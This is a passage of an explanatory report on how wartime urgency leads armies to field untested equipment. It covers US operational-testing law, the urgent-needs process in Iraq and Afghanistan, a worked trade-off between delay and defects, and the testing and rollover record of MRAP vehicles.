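# Wartime urgency and the fielding of immature military systems, from Iraq and Afghanistan to Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

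## Why weapons are tested before use, and what war changes

Armies at war often issue equipment and software to troops before anyone has shown that it works, or fails safely enough, in the conditions it will meet. This is called fielding an immature system. Armies do it because people also die when equipment arrives late. The United States rushed equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan for that reason, and Ukraine revises its drones week by week while soldiers are already using them. In Gaza and the 2026 Iran war, the debate shifted to software that proposes targets and how carefully people check its proposals. Much of the evidence comes from auditors, leaks and anonymous witnesses, and some of it is disputed.

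All of these cases depart from a peacetime routine, which in the United States is slow and fairly strict.

### From requirement to fielding

A military service first writes a requirement, say for a missile that one soldier can carry and that will destroy a tank. Officials approve development at a decision point called Milestone B. Contractors then build prototypes, and engineers test them. At Milestone C, officials approve production of a small first batch, known as low-rate initial production. According to PolicyRisk, a site that republishes federal law with summaries, this batch supplies realistic units for testing, gets a production line going, and lets output increase once the tests have gone well. The Pentagon decides on full production only after troops have tested the early units.

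All this takes years. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, estimated that 79 major programs would take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in 2019, as Military.com reported in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). At that pace, equipment requested in the first year of a war would arrive about 12 years later.

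Weapons go through two kinds of testing before use. Engineers run developmental tests to check whether a system meets its specification, and ordinary troops then try it in operational tests. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* section defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Effective means, roughly, that troops can accomplish the mission with it. Suitable covers reliability, maintenance, safety and transport, which determine whether a unit can keep the weapon in use.

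A system can pass the engineers' tests and still fail with troops. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) gives the example of Javelin, an anti-tank missile. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or the test office) required soldiers to carry the missile a representative distance before firing it. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because an external assembly of restraining pin and wiring was badly designed, and the Army redesigned it. With the C-17 transport aircraft, the Air Force saw no need for a large parachute drop before full production. The test office forced one, and it confirmed that when the aircraft flew in close formation, the turbulence behind them could make parachutes swing, partly deflate or collapse.

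Some tests add confidence without finding a new fault. The Army made more than 50 design changes to Javelin after its 1993 operational test and argued that passing technical tests was enough assurance. The test office insisted on another operational test before full production. That test took time and money, and it indicated that the changes had done no harm.

### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

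Before 1983, the Pentagon's head of operational testing reported to the under secretary responsible for developing the weapons. A congressional staffer quoted in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a Heritage Foundation paper (Asman, 1983), compared the Pentagon to students who write and grade their own exams.

In June 1983 Frank Conahan of GAO told a Senate committee about systems that the services had wanted to produce despite late or unfavourable tests. His testimony, *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, described new avionics for the B-52 bomber that the Air Force approved for production in July 1979, eleven months before operational testing began. The testers had only a few of the devices they needed to imitate Soviet defences, and some of those malfunctioned. The test manager told GAO he could not be sure the system would counter the threat. The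 Air Force deployed it anyway and planned to make any modifications later. Navy testers recommended against approving the F/A-18 for service in the attack role, partly because its range was too short, but the Navy still recommended full production. The Pentagon's summary sheet for Congress omitted the range problem.

All of this happened in peacetime. Conahan blamed "enormous pressures to proceed with production", among them the perceived threat, long lead times and special interests. So war intensifies a habit procurement officials already have.

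Congress created the test office that September, over what the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes as vehement objections from Pentagon leaders and the defence industry. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight, traces the decision to the Army's failed Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in combat. The President appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director can go straight to the Secretary of Defense without approval from the officials who buy weapons, but has only an advisory role in developmental testing.

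The services have complained about the office ever since, mostly about time and money. Testing delays both good and bad weapons, because nobody knows beforehand which ones work. Asman's 1983 answer to such complaints, that an independent tester would delay only the weapons that do not work, was therefore wrong.

Testing delays programs mostly because the problems it finds take time to fix. *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reviewed 115 late programs. In 87 of them, testing had exposed performance problems that needed attention before the program could move on. Trouble running the tests themselves, such as missing targets or ships, contributed to delays in only 26. The office was defending itself, but outside auditors came to a similar view. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reported that the military services could name only 42 programs out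 of 454 with serious disputes over operational testing. Of the ten that GAO examined closely, only a few involved considerable cost or delay. The test office's study left out every program that had slipped by less than six months, though, and a delay that is minor in a 12-year program can be very long for a unit taking casualties.

### What the law requires, and what it leaves open

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation must approve the test plan in writing before testing begins. Afterwards, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The manufacturer's employees may not help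 conduct the test, and computer modelling alone does not count as an operational test. A neighbouring section also requires live-fire testing. For a vehicle, this means taking a combat-ready example, loaded with fuel and ammunition, and firing at it the munitions it is likely to face in combat.

These rules have several openings, and they matter for everything that follows.

The main rule restricts production but does not bar early use. If the Pentagon decides to put a system into operation before the full-production decision, the director must report to the Secretary and Congress "as soon as practicable". A bad report does not stop a program either. POGO points to the F-35 fighter, which went ahead despite reports of serious deficiencies. The President may suspend the live-fire section "in time of war or mobilization", but the section on operational testing has no such clause. The operational-test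 rule covers only major programs, so many smaller purchases fall outside it.

Congress created a broader exemption from testing in December 2025. The current text of the law, in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, includes a new pathway that exempts programs the Secretary designates, as well as new software programs and certain related hardware, from the operational test otherwise required before full production. The test office keeps its access to their data but can no longer insist on a particular test. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the office's staff by more than half that May.

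### Three things urgency can cut

"Rushed into service" can mean quite different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

An army can choose to cut product testing, but war sometimes prevents a test without anyone deciding to skip it. GAO found that deploying the Joint STARS radar aircraft to Bosnia ruled out a planned test at the Army's National Training Center. An army can at least catch up on product testing later, while the system is in use, provided someone goes back and does it.

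An army can also cut training for the troops who will use a weapon. Untrained troops may do no better with a sound weapon than with a faulty one. In *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E*, the test office, DOT&E, reviewed a year of operational tests and found that 7 of the 20 newly discovered suitability problems were due to training and documentation. While planning a Javelin test, the office noticed that the Army had written no tactics for the missile.

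Another kind of check applies to each individual use of a system. It matters most for software that produces target recommendations, meaning people, buildings or objects that it proposes for attack. In human review, a person checks each recommendation before approving it. Software that passed every test could still propose the wrong house on a particular night, and its good average performance would not protect the people inside. Skipping a review saves only minutes, while skipping a test saves months, but the minutes add up over thousands of recommendations. Skipping reviews also leaves the software unchanged, so an inspector who examined only the software would not see that the check was missing.

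The accounts from Iraq, Afghanistan and Ukraine are mainly about testing and training, while those from Gaza and Iran are mainly about checks on each use of a system. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

### Delay against defect: a calculation

The basic trade-off in product testing is between the lives lost to delay and the lives saved by finding defects. Suppose a new system would save L lives a month, and testing would delay it by T months. Waiting loses L × T lives. Let p be the chance that the system has a serious defect, d the chance that testing would find an existing defect, and H the number of lives that would be lost if nobody found it. Testing saves p × d × H lives on average. The system should be tested first if p × d × H is larger than L × T, and fielded immediately otherwise.

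Suppose L = 10, T = 6, p = 0.2, d = 0.8 and H = 100. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented. Waiting would lose 10 × 6 = 60 lives, and testing would save 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, so on these inputs the army should field the system at once.

| Change to the example | Lives lost by waiting | Lives saved by testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 16 | Field now |
| Perfect test (d = 1) | 60 | 20 | Field now |
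| One-month test (T = 1) | 10 | 16 | Test first |
| System saves fewer lives (L = 2) | 12 | 16 | Test first |
| Defect much likelier (p = 0.8) | 60 | 64 | Test first |
| Defect far deadlier (H = 400) | 60 | 64 | Test first |

Even a perfect test would not make waiting six months worthwhile here, but a test that took less than about seven weeks would. If the test still takes six months, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a defect exceeds 75 percent or the harm exceeds 375 lives. The case for skipping tests is therefore strongest for simple equipment that protects soldiers who are dying now, and weakest for systems whose failure could kill a great many people at once.

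Real figures for p and d are scarce, but the test office's review of fiscal year 2015 allows a rough estimate. Of 75 operational tests that year, 48 revealed significant problems, and 29 of those revealed problems that nobody had known about. The office can count only the problems it found, so these rates correspond to p times d. At a rate of 29 out of 75, testing in the example saves about 39 lives, still fewer than 60. At 48 out of 75, it saves 64, which is more than 60. The lower figure is fairer, since nobody needs a test to discover a fault they already know about. Even that figure overstates the benefit of testing, because "significant" meant serious enough to hurt the office's evaluation, and many such faults would kill no one. But most of these systems had already been through developmental testing, and a product bought in a hurry with neither kind of test could well be worse.

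The formula also assumes that fixing a defect takes no time once testers find it. If the repair took another year, the army in the example would lose 120 lives while waiting, in order to prevent the loss of 100. It would do better to field the faulty system and warn the users.

A bigger problem is L, because the argument for speed depends on the system saving lives, and an operational test is partly meant to find out whether it does. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the system works at all, the expected number of lives lost by waiting drops from 60 to 15, and testing first is the better choice. Those odds are pessimistic but not absurd. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E judged 4 of the 11 systems it could assess to be operationally effective, and over the previous nine years the share was 53 percent.

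The formula also does not distinguish between the lives of a system's users and those of other people. A paratrooper under a collapsing parachute is a user, but some systems also endanger people who have no say in their use. The Patriot air-defence system missed some of its key performance requirements in operational testing in 2002. In Iraq the next year it did well against simple ballistic missiles, but Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three allied airmen, according to the test office's 2014 briefing. The missed requirements do not prove what caused the shootdowns. When a system recommends targets, speed may benefit soldiers on one side of a front line while errors harm civilians on the other. American live-fire rules put the "primary emphasis" on casualties among a system's own users, and a commander in a hurry is likely to do the same.

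Finally, H does damage whether or not anyone records it. GAO's 1983 report *Better Planning And Management Of Threat Simulators And Aerial Targets Is Crucial* called operational testing the most effective way to learn a weapon's worth "under peacetime conditions". In war, combat also reveals a weapon's worth, and an army can repair faults as they appear. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate reliability growth, but it depends on someone noticing the faults. A gunner whose missile fails to launch knows at once and will report it. If software identifies the wrong house as a target and a strike destroys it, the records may list the house as one more enemy position.

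## How the United States bought equipment urgently for Iraq and Afghanistan

In Iraq and Afghanistan, insurgents attacked American troops with roadside bombs (improvised explosive devices) and kept changing how they built and placed them. Marines pushed rollers ahead of their trucks to set off buried bombs early, then asked for armour under the cab because they expected insurgents to adapt. The Pentagon's ordinary buying system was too slow to keep up. According to GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010), officials took up to 10 months on average to approve a requirement, and budgeting took nearly two years from planning to the first spending.

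Troops therefore relied on "urgent needs" requests, which the Pentagon handles outside normal procurement. An urgent need is a formal request from forces in combat for something required to prevent deaths or mission failure. The Army had accepted such requests since 1987 but received at most about 20 a year before the wars. By 2009 it was receiving about 290 a month, and its headquarters had added no staff to deal with them.

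Army officials estimated that about 97 percent of these requests were for equipment the Army already had, needed, for instance, because it had sent artillery troops to serve as infantry. That leaves roughly nine requests a month for something new, and these carried most of the risk of fielding immature systems.

Some of the urgency was also avoidable. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), the Pentagon knew before 2003 that mines were the main threat to its trucks in this kind of war, and that mine-resistant vehicles were available. It went into Iraq without having bought any for the purpose.

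### One request, step by step

The Pentagon classed requests that concerned more than one service as joint urgent operational needs. In 2004 it set up a small office, the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, to remove obstacles to meeting them, and in July 2005 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a procedure for handling them.

Army troops in Afghanistan were encountering buried bombs that exploded when a vehicle pressed on a plate. They wanted a detector they could mount on the Husky, a mine-detection vehicle. An officer ranked colonel or above must submit such a request, and commanders in the war zone decide whether to endorse it. They endorsed this one on 20 October 2007.

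An endorsed request goes next to the combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a whole region, which for both wars was U.S. Central Command. If Central Command agrees, the Joint Staff in Washington validates the request by checking whether the gap threatens lives or a mission. The Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell then looks for a sponsor, a service or agency that will find the money and choose an office to do the work. Requests about roadside bombs normally went to the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO), which had its own funds from Congress and took on the Husky detector.

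The detector was an experimental ground-penetrating radar. Testing began in March 2008, and JIEDDO approved the purchase of 30 that September. The first reached Bagram Airfield in February 2009, 497 days after commanders endorsed the request. Despite the long wait, testing was incomplete. The Pentagon's inspector general found that JIEDDO had decided to produce the system in large numbers before determining whether it was effective and suitable.

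The original target for meeting urgent needs was 120 days. Officials found this too hard and informally stretched it to two years, a limit Congress later wrote into law.

### Finding the money

GAO followed 23 urgent requests: 11 joint, 6 from the Army and 6 from the Marine Corps. Trouble finding money lengthened the wait for 11 of the 23. The auditors picked the requests by hand, so the proportions may not hold for urgent requests in general.

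Troops in Afghanistan waited 474 days for communications equipment, and for 131 of those days the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell was trying to settle which service would pay. Troops in Iraq waited 509 days for X-ray vans that could reveal explosives hidden in cars, although the vans were already on sale. The Army took 293 days to move the money and another four months to award a contract. Skipping tests would not have shortened these funding and contracting delays.

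Under the rapid acquisition authority Congress granted in 2004, the Secretary of Defense could personally determine, in writing, that troops had died for lack of some piece of equipment. The Secretary could then draw up to $100 million in total from any Pentagon funds available that year and appoint a senior official to buy the equipment, with the goal of awarding a contract within 15 days. That official could waive laws and rules on requirements, contracting and testing.

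The Pentagon hardly used this authority, though it appears to give broad permission to field immature systems. From 2005 to 2009 the Pentagon invoked it four times, for $170 million in all, to buy two kinds of bomb jammer and a drone. Officials told GAO that the services rarely asked for it because the money would come out of their existing programs.

In 2011 Congress relaxed the condition from deaths to casualties, which include the wounded, and doubled the annual limit to $200 million. Thomas Dee, director of the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, gave Seffers a more positive account in *Urgent Warfighter Needs Trigger Rapid Response*. Dee's office had used the authority to move about $90 million to a sniper-detection system that the Army was already developing, and the contract followed a month later.

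### Thirty-one organisations

JIEDDO began in 2003 as an Army task force and became a joint organisation in 2006. It watched for new threats, processed requests and developed equipment at the same time. Of the roughly 225 joint requests that the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell received between 2004 and early 2010, 123 concerned roadside bombs.

The Army's Rapid Equipping Force, created in 2002, was much smaller. Units could apply to it directly, and its director could approve requests, usually for commercial or existing equipment. Army officials told GAO that units often based their urgent requests on equipment the group had offered them, so the idea for an "urgent need" did not always come from the troops.

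By 2011 the system for meeting urgent requests had itself become a bureaucracy. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) counted at least 31 bodies with a significant role in it and eight separate routes for submitting a request. The Pentagon could not readily say what the system cost, so the auditors asked each body how much money it had received. The total was at least $76.9 billion for 2005 to 2010, and may have been higher because some bodies gave no figures. The task force buying mine-resistant vehicles received $40.4 billion, and the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) received $19.5 billion. The $170 million that the Pentagon had moved under its rapid acquisition authority is about 0.2 percent of the known total.

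With so many organisations involved, some duplicated each other's work. The Army and the Marine Corps each developed mine rollers, partly or wholly with JIEDDO's money. Officials disagreed about which were better, and nobody had tested them side by side. JIEDDO told GAO that it could not make the services buy one rather than the other.

Trying several solutions at once can make sense when nobody knows which will work, but only if someone compares the results. GAO acknowledged that merging such efforts might stifle innovation.

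### How long urgent projects took

GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) chose its cases more systematically. It started with 70 joint needs that the Joint Staff had validated between April 2008 and December 2010. It selected all 14 that would cost more than $100 million and 14 at random from the rest, then dropped three. The remaining 25 needs had led to 45 projects, 30 of which had usable dates from validation to fielding.

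Of the 30 projects, 26 had met the two-year goal or expected to. Nineteen of those had already delivered something, and the other seven were only forecast to meet the goal. Those forecasts are somewhat doubtful, since more than half of the 30 projects had fallen behind their own schedules, 12 of them by three months or more.

The two-year period also began only when a request was validated. In 13 of its earlier case studies, GAO had found records showing that requests took from 6 to 446 days to get from a first document to endorsement by commanders in the war zone. Officers in Iraq and Afghanistan often had to learn the paperwork on the job, and reviewers who had received little training themselves sometimes rejected requests because of personal preference.

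The projects that had delivered took a median of 13 months from validation, compared with the 12 years that major programs now average. This comparison overstates the urgent process's speed advantage, because most of these projects bought or adapted existing products.

Two practices were associated with faster projects. Projects that could use an existing contract reached contract award in a median of 5.5 months, against 11.5 for the others. Where officials worked with Central Command to refine the request, equipment arrived in 7.5 months rather than 16. The groups were small, and easier projects may have been more likely to use these practices. Faster contracting also had drawbacks, since most projects skipped competition and many let companies start work before agreeing on a price.

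Testing also took time, though GAO did not measure how much. In one project, the testers asked for three to four months, but the schedule allowed eight weeks. In another, JIEDDO tested two handheld detectors for buried bombs, and both initially failed to meet requirements. Army engineers fixed one. The tests and JIEDDO's selection process contributed to a 10-month wait for funding. Without the tests, however, soldiers might have received the detector that JIEDDO had originally chosen, whose faults took longer to fix.

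### When new technology made things slower

GAO found that immature or complex technology lengthened the wait for urgently needed equipment in 14 of its 23 cases, and seven of those projects were also short of money. Two requests were for a device that drives people away by heating their skin, which troops never received. In May 2005, forces in Iraq asked for bomb-disposal helmets with night vision, and five years later nobody had built a working prototype.

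The Joint Chiefs' 2005 procedure should have screened out such requests, because it ruled out solutions that required a new technology. But the Pentagon memorandum governing the later steps had no such limit, and no one was clearly responsible for enforcing the Joint Chiefs' rule. Sponsors complained to GAO that people often overstated how mature a technology was.

The 2012 figures complicate this finding. They cover the 21 projects that had delivered equipment by then.

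| Type of project | Number | Median months, validation to contract | Median months, contract to fielding | Median months in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought off the shelf | 8 | 9.5 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Modified an existing product | 9 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Developed new technology | 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

New technology took the longest to arrive after a contract was signed, but its total time was the shortest. GAO attributed this to work done before the sponsor assigned the task. All 13 projects that modified a product or developed a new one built on such work, as did only three of the eight off-the-shelf purchases. The total for new technology therefore leaves out some of the time spent developing it.

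Four projects are also a small sample, and three of them answered the same request for wide-area surveillance. The table leaves out projects that never delivered anything, which would include the worst cases of immature technology. None of the four met its own schedule. So new technology does not always make an urgent project slower overall, but it does make the delivery date harder to trust, which matters to a commander planning an operation around that date.

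The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended in 2009 that urgent purchases rely on proven technology and that researchers take over needs that proven technology could not meet. By that standard, the most worrying figure in the table is the 9.5 months that officials took to reach a contract for products already on the market.

### The Marine Corps request that stalled

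Marines had been complaining about delays of this kind for years. POGO's *Government Audit* summarizes a September 2007 Naval Audit Service report on 29 urgent Marine Corps requests. The auditors found that officials took about six months on average to identify and validate a solution, before anyone could deliver it. They called this excessive for troops at war and judged the process "not effective". The Marine Corps could not say what stage many of the requests had reached.

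The best-known case began on 17 February 2005, when a Marine commander requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq. That June the head of the Marine Corps decided instead to replace every Humvee there with a more heavily armoured version. In August the command responsible for urgent requests stopped work on the one for mine-resistant vehicles. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the command never drew up a plan, looked for money or presented the choice to the council that could have approved a purchase.

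The Marine Corps had a reasonable case for buying more armoured Humvees. They were already in production, so ordering more was the quickest way to give troops better protection. But they did not adequately protect people from bombs exploding underneath, and those attacks were increasing, so buying them as a stopgap did not justify dropping the other request.

Commanders in Iraq requested the vehicles again through the joint process in May and July 2006. In May 2007, more than two years after the first request, the Secretary of Defense made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority. After a Marine Corps adviser's study alleged that the inaction had cost Marines their lives, the Corps asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to investigate. The Inspector General found no evidence of criminal negligence.

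The complaint that the process was too slow is consistent here with the warning against immature technology, because the vehicles used a design that had already been through several generations. Once the Pentagon wanted them, manufacturers moved quickly. One company made 10 in February 2007, and by March 2008 the total had reached 6,935. GAO credited simple, flexible requirements and the decision not to wait for new technology. The two lost years had produced no extra testing and no better design, so in the terms of the earlier calculation, troops bore the full harm of waiting without any benefit.

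### Nobody knew how well the equipment worked

The officials in charge of the joint process had no formal way to learn how well equipment was working in the field. When the Joint Staff tried to create one in 2007, the combatant commands replied that they were busy running wars and that feedback was the services' job. The services thought it was the commands' job because the commands were using the equipment. The proposal failed, partly because of this disagreement.

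None of the databases GAO examined recorded whether equipment had been effective once troops had it. The Army's policy was to close a request 120 days after the planned delivery date if it had received no update, so its records could list a request as finished without confirmation that anything had arrived. In one case, troops who had asked for round-the-clock aerial surveillance received a system that worked only by day, and it stayed in the field for more than 18 months.

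The Army assessed equipment it had sponsored, but the assessments covered only the Army's own concerns. A year later, most of the organizations GAO surveyed still did not collect all the data they needed to judge performance, and one said its evidence of success was largely anecdotal.

The overall benefit of the urgent process is hard to judge. Dee told Seffers about real successes, such as guided parachutes that the Army had made accurate to within a hundred metres and delivered within seven months of the request, but he was describing his own office's work and chose the examples. The 2012 audit mainly examined how quickly equipment arrived, so a project could count as a success under the two-year goal even if the equipment disappointed its users.

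### What lasted, and how Britain did it

In 2009 the Defense Science Board proposed a separate agency for rapid purchases. Some officials disliked the idea, partly because the Secretary of Defense had publicly asked why the Pentagon needed to bypass its own institutions to protect its troops. In June 2011 the Pentagon instead created a group of senior officials to set priorities and remove obstacles for joint requests. In January 2012 it added joint urgent needs to its regular rules for deciding what to buy.

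The procedures outlasted the organisations. The Pentagon merged JIEDDO into another agency in 2016, and the Army closed the Rapid Equipping Force in 2021.

Britain fought in both wars and had a similar scheme, called Urgent Operational Requirements. The main difference was that the Treasury paid most of the cost of approved purchases from its central reserve, outside the regular defence budget, so the armed services had less reason to argue over whose program would lose money. Britain also bought the equipment for a particular operation, and the Ministry of Defence had to decide later whether to keep each item permanently and pay for its upkeep. That gave officials a chance to ask whether the equipment had been worth having, but only after troops had relied on it in combat.

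## What happened to equipment sent early to Iraq and Afghanistan

The Pentagon let requests for mine-resistant vehicles stall for two years, then rushed to buy them, ordering, testing and fielding them at the same time. These Mine Resistant Ambush Protected vehicles, or MRAPs, are tall, heavy trucks with a V-shaped hull that deflects the blast of a bomb buried in the road. Manufacturers built nearly 28,000 in five years, and 24,059 went to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *Biden, Carter Applaud Team MRAP as Production Ends* (Parrish, 2012).

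MRAPs were the largest urgent purchase of these wars, and on the whole they did what the troops needed. A lighter version of the MRAP and two airborne surveillance systems did worse.

### What the Pentagon knew when it ordered MRAPs

The best early evidence that MRAPs protected troops came from combat. The Marines had 65 MRAPs in Iraq, and a Marine general told Congress that people in them had been four or five times safer than people in armoured Humvees. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told reporters he had read about 300 bomb attacks on Marine MRAPs that had killed no Marines. He said this "certainly got my attention," according to Joint Base Charleston.

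This was weaker evidence than a proper test would have given, because nobody had controlled the size of the bombs and some of these vehicles carried bomb-disposal teams, whose work differs from an ordinary patrol's. But roadside bombs were causing about 75 percent of American casualties, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), so even a moderately safer truck could save many people.

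In early 2007 the Pentagon ordered four vehicles from each of nine companies. One company could not deliver in time and another's vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements, so the Marine Corps, which ran the program, ended both contracts. It then ordered 395 more vehicles from five of the remaining seven companies while testing continued.

### Testing while buying

The testers first checked whether the vehicle would protect its crew from a bomb, the most important question, and made the tests harder as they went.

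| Tests | Dates | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| First developmental round | March to June 2007 | Basic blast protection and driving, with a short trial by users |
| Second developmental round | Spring 2007 to mid-2008 | Higher blast protection and longer drives, with radios and other electronics fitted |
| Third developmental round | Mid-2007 to August 2008 (planned) | Newer threats, electromagnetic pulse, decontamination, and 12,000 miles of driving per vehicle |
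| Operational tests | October 2007 to June 2008 | Troops carrying out simulated missions based on Iraq and Afghanistan |

Purchases ran far ahead of this schedule. The five main manufacturers had delivered 871 vehicles by September 2007, just before operational testing began, and 9,121 by the following May, while testing was still going on.

The first round of testing eliminated vehicles from Oshkosh Truck, Textron and Protected Vehicles. According to DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, an entry in the test office's annual report, they had shortfalls in blast protection, driving performance and usefulness on missions. The Pentagon had already ordered more than 100 vehicles from two of the rejected companies, and the government had to accept them because they met the terms of their contracts. Ordering them before testing wasted money, but the government never sent them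 to combat units.

Most of the other vehicles met the blast requirement in the first round. The driving tests went worse, and GAO reported problems with reliability, handling and safety in every manufacturer's vehicles. The details were classified. Some of the problems limited the missions a vehicle could perform, and fixing them could mean modifying thousands of trucks the military already had.

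The operational tests covered six types. The following year's edition of DOT&E's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* rated all six effective and able to protect their crews against the threats named in the requirements. It rated two, the RG-33L and the RG-31, unsuitable because they broke down too often. The RG-33L was also difficult to tow, a serious drawback because the vehicles were expected to be hit by explosives. By then, the makers of these two types had orders for about 2,800 of the 14,173 vehicles ordered.

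Two of the six MRAP types were unsuitable, but programs that followed the normal route did no better. Of the eight systems on which DOT&E sent full-production reports in one year, four were unsuitable, also mostly because of poor reliability. These numbers are small, but they give no sign that the rush made MRAPs less reliable than other new equipment. The rush did leave faults in vehicles that troops were already using because, as DOT&E noted, there was little opportunity to change the design first.

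The program also saved a lot of time on steps other than testing. The Pentagon gave MRAP contracts priority over other work in the same factories, paid to expand steel and tyre production, and relaxed a rule on where armour steel could come from. It bought the trucks without radios or bomb jammers and had a Navy centre in Charleston, South Carolina, install them. The first ten trucks waited there for about 14 days and then took another 14 to finish. By March 2008 the centre was getting each truck through in under ten days, despite having to handle 27 different equipment layouts.

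Buying MRAPs from several manufacturers sped up production but made maintenance harder, because each manufacturer's truck needed its own parts and procedures. The program had also originally planned for a small fleet with a short life. *The Great MRAP Debate* (Breaking Defense, 2012) recounts a reporter's meeting with mechanics at Bagram Airfield who had lost a special nut while replacing an oil pan on a new MRAP. The truck sat idle for weeks until a replacement nut arrived.

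### Rollovers and weight

The high crew compartment that protected people in MRAPs from bombs also made the trucks liable to tip over. Jennifer Malone, the Pentagon's lead safety officer for MRAPs, said engineers knew this from the start (Miles, 2008, *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents*). Officials fielded the trucks anyway because of the bombs, and tried to manage the danger with driver training and restrictions on speed and terrain.

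By late July 2008, when almost 10,000 MRAPs were in the war zones, the vehicles had been in 78 accidents. Of the 78, 43 involved rollovers and five were fatal. In one, three American special forces soldiers drowned when their RG-31 rolled into a canal in Afghanistan, according to an Associated Press report in the Honolulu Advertiser. The RG-31 was the smallest MRAP. Power steering and quick acceleration could also lull drivers into treating the truck as a bigger Humvee, CBS News reported.

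MRAP rollovers fell from ten in April to six in May and three in June, even as about 215 more vehicles arrived every week. Better training may explain some of the drop, but so may drier weather, since spring rains had softened road shoulders. The raw counts also don't show that MRAPs were more dangerous to drive than the vehicles they replaced. New America's *Understanding the Shocking Death Toll in Military Vehicle Rollovers* (2024) found that Humvees were involved in most military rollovers, though a fair comparison would need the number of each type of vehicle and the miles driven.

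The weight of MRAPs caused problems besides rollovers. In late 2007 the Marines cut their planned purchase from 3,700 to about 2,300. One reason was that MRAPs could not pursue insurgents off-road or cross most bridges, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The Marines also needed fewer MRAPs because bomb attacks had fallen sharply, and their strategy required troops to get out and deal with local people.

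Insurgents responded to armoured Humvees with larger bombs and with explosively formed penetrators, which fire a slug of metal through heavy armour. The Pentagon considered a tougher vehicle, the MRAP II, but bought only test vehicles at first, and by late 2008 it had not decided to buy more. It could wait because troops already had the original MRAP. The test office had also warned that the extra armour needed against penetrators could make existing vehicles perform worse.

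### A lighter truck that could not leave the road

In September 2008 the program bought 822 MaxxPro Dashes, a smaller, lighter MRAP meant to handle difficult ground better. The standard MaxxPro had passed its operational tests, so the Dash may have seemed a small change.

Testers finished the Dash's operational test in December 2009, fifteen months after the purchase. DOT&E's *MRAP Family of Vehicles* judged the Dash "not operationally effective" for Afghanistan because it could not handle cross-country terrain. It was also unreliable, averaging 121 miles between failures serious enough to disrupt a mission, against a requirement of 600. Army vehicles in Iraq averaged about 484 miles a month. At that mileage, a Dash would have had about four such failures a month, compared with fewer than one for a truck that met the requirement.

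Another MRAP, the Cougar, had already been fitted with independent suspension, which lets each wheel move separately, and it coped well with similar ground. The program planned to fix the Dash by giving it the same kind of suspension, then test it again. A modified version of a proven vehicle can still be immature, because it may be meant for conditions in which it hasn't been proven. Testers had shown that the MaxxPro could carry troops along roads, but the Pentagon bought the Dash for ground where nobody had shown that it would work.

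### How many lives did MRAPs save?

The Pentagon spent about $45 billion on MRAPs. It first estimated that they had saved as many as 40,000 lives. According to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*, an official conceded a year later that this was overstated, and the Pentagon released a new figure of more than 2,000, which covered only Afghanistan. Gates replied that nobody could determine the number, but said it was in the thousands.

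The claim that MRAPs prevented 40,000 deaths was never plausible. The Army lost an average of 34 soldiers a month in Iraq from May 2004 to March 2010, or about 2,400 in total. Even with the other services and Afghanistan included, 40,000 is many times the number of deaths that occurred.

Supporters of MRAPs usually compared how people in different vehicles fared when a bomb hit. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, said that troops in MRAPs were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees. Diplomatic Courier's *Morbid Math* gave a casualty rate, counting both killed and injured, of 22 percent for armoured Humvees and 6 percent for MRAPs. On those figures, Carter's claim is impossible if taken literally, because at least 78 percent of people in Humvees survived and even a perfect vehicle could multiply the survival rate by only about 1.3. He may have meant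 that deaths were 14 times rarer.

Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist who had lobbied the Marine Corps to buy MRAPs, cited a more modest figure from the Pentagon's inspector general, that similar bomb attacks had killed four or five soldiers in armoured Humvees for every one in an MRAP. This agrees fairly well with the Marines' early experience.

Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, asked instead whether units that received MRAPs lost fewer soldiers overall. The two economists used restricted Pentagon data on about a fifth of the Army's battalions in Iraq, with 3,673 monthly observations from 424 units. In simplified form, their model for each type of unit was:

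deaths in a month = a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + a₃q₃ + other factors + random error

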